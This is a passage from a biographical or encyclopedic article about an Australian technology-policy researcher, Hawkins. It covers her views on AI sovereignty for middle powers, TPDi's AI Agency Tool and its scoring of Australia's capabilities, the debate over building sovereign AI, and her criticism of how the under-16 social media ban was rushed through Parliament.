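Hawkins argues that AI sovereignty is a matter of degree, and that a country such as Australia should use what other countries need from it as leverage to get the AI it can't make itself. She also wants stronger rules for technology companies, but has criticised the Australian government for rushing such rules, especially the ban on social media accounts for under-16s.

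### Sovereignty and middle powers

In November 2025 Hawkins discussed her Oxford research on a podcast from Carnegie India, a think tank. According to the notes to Ranjan and Hawkins (2025), *Scarcity, Sovereignty, Strategy*, they covered the three levels of compute sovereignty, why a yes-or-no view of sovereignty is misleading, and how countries are trying to secure compute through public investment, regional collaboration and cross-border projects.

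Hawkins argued for a "people-centric" strategy that balances access to compute with sustainability and a country's long-term priorities, rather than treating more data centres as a goal in themselves. This advice is sensible but general, and a finance minister would still have to decide whether to pay for a data centre or rent chips abroad.

In August 2025, she and Weaver published an essay in the magazine Australian Foreign Affairs advising middle powers, countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China. They proposed an Interoperable Tech Regulation Initiative, a group of countries that would support one another in regulating technology within their own borders. In Riley's *Building a multilateral coalition for global tech regulation*, Weaver explained that if anyone used economic coercion against one member, the others would "in principle" stand with it.

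The proposal fits the Oxford research, which suggests that a small country has little power to regulate AI training alone because developers can train elsewhere. The promise of support would be hard to keep, though. If Washington threatened tariffs over an Australian law, the other members would have to risk tariffs themselves to defend a law they hadn't written.

Hawkins returned to the subject in February 2026 with an article on what the "rupture of the world order" means for technology policy. According to the Australian podcaster Stilgherrian (2026), she set out three priorities for middle powers over the next six months, but his summary does not name them. AI safety came up when he interviewed her and Weaver that March, but no statement by Hawkins on catastrophic risk from AI has been found.

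### The AI Agency Tool

TPDi has developed a method for assessing countries based on the argument against all-or-nothing sovereignty. It published a discussion paper in November 2025, took comments until 15 December, and released the final version in June 2026 after consulting more than 250 experts.

The institute uses the term "AI agency" for a country's power to shape its AI future, whether or not it controls every part of the technology. The Australian Computer Society, which helped fund the work, says in its summary, *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2025), that the discussion paper proposed *replacing* the idea of sovereignty. The final report has a softer title, *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026), and TPDi now says that agency is a practical way to pursue sovereignty.

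Hawkins is probably a named author of the report. TPDi's announcement, reprinted in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Research reveals Australia’s AI advantages are overlooked*, calls her the lead author, but the policy library APO lists only Hodgman, Lehdonvirta (who led Hawkins's Oxford team) and Page. APO's list looks incomplete, though, because its page for Rebecca Razavi links Razavi to the report too.

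The tool divides AI into 103 capabilities, up from 101 in the draft. They fall into six layers: infrastructure and resources, data, models and applications, innovation and adoption, skills, and governance. Assessors work through each capability in four steps:

1. They give it a **maturity rating** for how developed it is in the country.
2. They give it a **sovereignty rating**, based on control, access, choice and leverage.
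3. They assess its **global scarcity**.
4. They combine all three into an **agency score**, which TPDi describes as a measure of national competitive advantage.

Strategic and critical minerals are one of eight capabilities in which TPDi gives Australia a "very high" score. The institute's announcement doesn't break that score down, but Australia's general position suggests how the steps apply:

| What assessors consider | Australia's critical minerals |
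|---|---|
| Maturity | Mining is well developed, refining much less so |
| Control | The deposits are under Australian law, though foreign companies own some of the mines |
| Access | Australia relies on partners, above all China, to refine much of what it digs up |
| Choice | It would need other refiners and buyers if China stopped buying |
| Leverage | Other countries need the minerals and want suppliers outside China |
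| Scarcity | Few countries mine as much lithium or rare earths |
| Agency score | Very high |

The score is meant to lead to a decision. The government's 2025 National AI Plan makes no significant commitment on minerals, so TPDi lists them among the areas to prioritise next, through more investment or better coordination. Hawkins suggests using the minerals to secure a supply of advanced AI chips. She cites as a precedent the prime minister's use of Australian gas to secure diesel.

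The comparison with gas is imperfect because lithium goes mainly into batteries, and the companies that design and make AI chips are not the main buyers of Australian ore. Any exchange of minerals for chips would therefore have to be a deal between governments. *AI+ implementation and the limits of Australia's minerals leverage*, published by Asialink, a centre at the University of Melbourne, warns that raw exports will bring Australia less and less strategic benefit as China becomes more self-reliant. Asialink sees more promise in processing the minerals at home with cheap renewable energy, but says permitting delays and the lack of a coherent strategy are holding this back. A very high score for minerals may therefore overstate what Australia could get for them today.

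Besides minerals, the "very high" group consists of five kinds of data (medical, geospatial, environmental, demographic and infrastructure), computer vision models, and international influence. Another 58 capabilities scored "high", 35 scored between "high" and "low", and only two scored "low". Hawkins told Spatial Source, in *Geospatial features strongly in Australian AI report* (2026), that Australia is "in a stronger position than we give ourselves credit for".

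Australia's 66 high or very high scores are an optimistic assessment of a country whose AI capabilities TPDi mostly rates as "emerging". The two findings are compatible because the scores measure advantage over other countries. Australia can score well on a capability that is still immature at home if it is scarce elsewhere, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that Australia is good at something.

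TPDi also concluded that every significant commitment in the National AI Plan matches the evidence. Some of its funders have reason to like that result, since the plan is the federal government's own and supports data centres and public cloud, which Amazon and Microsoft sell. But Salivio (2026), in *Australia has high AI agency in eight capabilities*, reports that TPDi also found gaps in regulatory oversight, in computing for the public sector, and in models that reflect Australia's cultures. Significant commitments supported only two of the eight greatest strengths, geospatial data and international influence.

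### Should Australia build its own AI?

TPDi rates Australia's competitive advantage as low in making AI chips and in building frontier models (the most capable AI systems). It says that leaving these out of the national plan is not necessarily a failing, and it does not recommend that Australia try to lead in everything.

Others think Australia needs its own models. Simon Kriss argued for this in 2025 in *Scott Farquhar is wrong*, a reply to the Atlassian co-founder's claim that Australia didn't need to build its own foundation models. (Atlassian is one of TPDi's funders.) The risk of relying on foreign models became more concrete in June 2026, when the US government banned foreign use of Anthropic's best models, according to Spatial Source.

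By September the Australian government wanted American companies to train frontier models in Australia, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026). In October local technology companies and AI experts told a Senate committee that this wasn't enough. They wanted Australia to develop its own AI "from the ground up", according to Hendry's *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (2026). They also wanted the government to buy from local companies in the national interest, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements, which often require it to let foreign firms compete for public contracts.

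Two data centre companies explained the reasoning in submissions to an AI inquiry that week, quoted in The Queenslander's *Tech companies fight to convince Aussies of benefits* (2026). ResetData wanted Australia to keep control of enough infrastructure and skills to run strategically important work, warning that such capability "cannot be created quickly once it becomes urgent". Macquarie Technology said that having a data centre in the country does not guarantee control, which depends on who owns and controls the model and whether access would survive a crisis.

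Both companies would profit from the policies they recommend. But the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering, which doesn't sell data centre space, also called for sovereign AI to be a national priority in its *Submission to the inquiry into artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026). Hawkins and her Oxford colleagues had already made Macquarie's point about location when they distinguished where a data centre is from who owns it.

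TPDi had already answered the general charge in June, writing that agency involves no "rejection, dilution or abandonment" of sovereignty. It argues that most countries "cannot, and need not" lead in and control every AI capability. That's convincing against anyone who wants Australia to make everything itself, but ResetData asked only for enough local capacity to run important work. TPDi itself lists public-sector computing as a critical gap, so the two agree on more than they appear to when they argue about sovereignty.

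They differ more on models, where a score based on competitive advantage can be misleading. A country may most need the capability in which it has the least advantage, just as it may keep a fuel reserve even if it is bad at producing oil. The tool considers resilience under "choice", but a single score can hide a serious weakness there. A country can still get some protection without training a frontier model. If an American company cut off its service, Australian hospitals could run a downloaded model on chips already in the country, though it would probably be less capable than the one they had lost.

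The United States Studies Centre, a think tank at the University of Sydney, would rely more on negotiation. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, it recommends that Australia seek access to the same AI capabilities that Americans have at home, along with a reliable American supply of computing inside Australia for sensitive uses. Like Hawkins, the centre sees minerals as leverage. Such an agreement would give Washington more to lose by cutting Australia off, but Australia would still depend on Washington to honour it.

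Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, appointed in August 2026 with sovereign AI in its remit, took some ideas from each side. Its November report backed data centres and frontier training in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. It also recommended reserving some computing capacity for domestic use and placing conditions on companies that train advanced models in the country. The government is free to reject these recommendations.

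### Regulation and the under-16 ban

In January 2025, Hawkins told Panichi that it is wrong to see regulation of technology companies as "anti-tech" (*New Australian tech-policy think-tank won't be 'anti-tech,' key official says*, 2025). She thought large technology companies should be regulated, but that developing policy need not always lead to legislation. Some companies still worried that TPDi's proposals would add to the rules they face.

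Her most detailed criticism of a particular law had appeared a month earlier, while she was still at ANU. Parliament had just set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop younger children from having accounts, and penalises companies that fail to do so, but not children or their parents.

The case for the ban is that social media harms children and a single family can do little about it. In *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones, social media and overprotective parenting for a rise in mental illness among young people. A parent who keeps one child off social media may cut that child off from friends, but an age limit applies to the friends too. The communications minister, Michelle Rowland, said that as a mother of two she understood parents' anxiety. About two-thirds of Australians supported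 the ban.

Hawkins (2024), in *Australia’s Online Safety Populism*, agreed that platforms do harm, through addictive design and exploitative use of data, and that they spend too little on safety. She left open whether an age limit was a good idea. Her objection was to how the government had made the decision:

- **Speed.** The government introduced the bill on 21 November 2024 and Parliament passed it within about a week. The public had 24 hours to make submissions to a three-day committee inquiry.
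- **Who was heard.** Ministers appealed to parents and gave too little weight to researchers, children's organisations and young people. The critics included the National Children's Commissioner and more than 100 Australian academics.
- **What was left out.** The government put off harder privacy reforms, such as a requirement that companies use personal data fairly and a right for people to sue them directly.
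- **Consultation for show.** The government chose its policy more than a month before it received an independent review of the Online Safety Act, the law that the ban amended.

Hawkins's strongest complaint is about speed, because one day is too short for a charity to prepare evidence on a law like this. Her privacy argument is weaker. Better privacy law would limit what platforms do with children's data, but it would not keep children off the platforms, which is what supporters of the ban wanted. A government could do both, but Hawkins worried that the ban would make people think the problem had been dealt with.

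The ban took effect on 10 December 2025. Stilgherrian notes that by the end of March 2026, Meta, TikTok and Google were under investigation for allegedly breaking it. In September the researchers Daniel Angus and Christine Parker wrote that the ban had an "enforcement problem" that new laws aimed to fix. Their article is listed by ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making.

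These problems fit Hawkins's warning about passing laws and leaving the details for later. A slower process might not have worked better, because checking the ages of millions of users is difficult however long Parliament debates it. The problems also don't show whether children are better off, which depends on how many have actually left the platforms and what they do instead.

The government has also promised a "digital duty of care", which would make companies responsible for preventing harm on their platforms. This is closer to the systemic reform Hawkins asked for because it would apply to how a service works for all its users. In March 2026 the government was still under pressure to introduce it.
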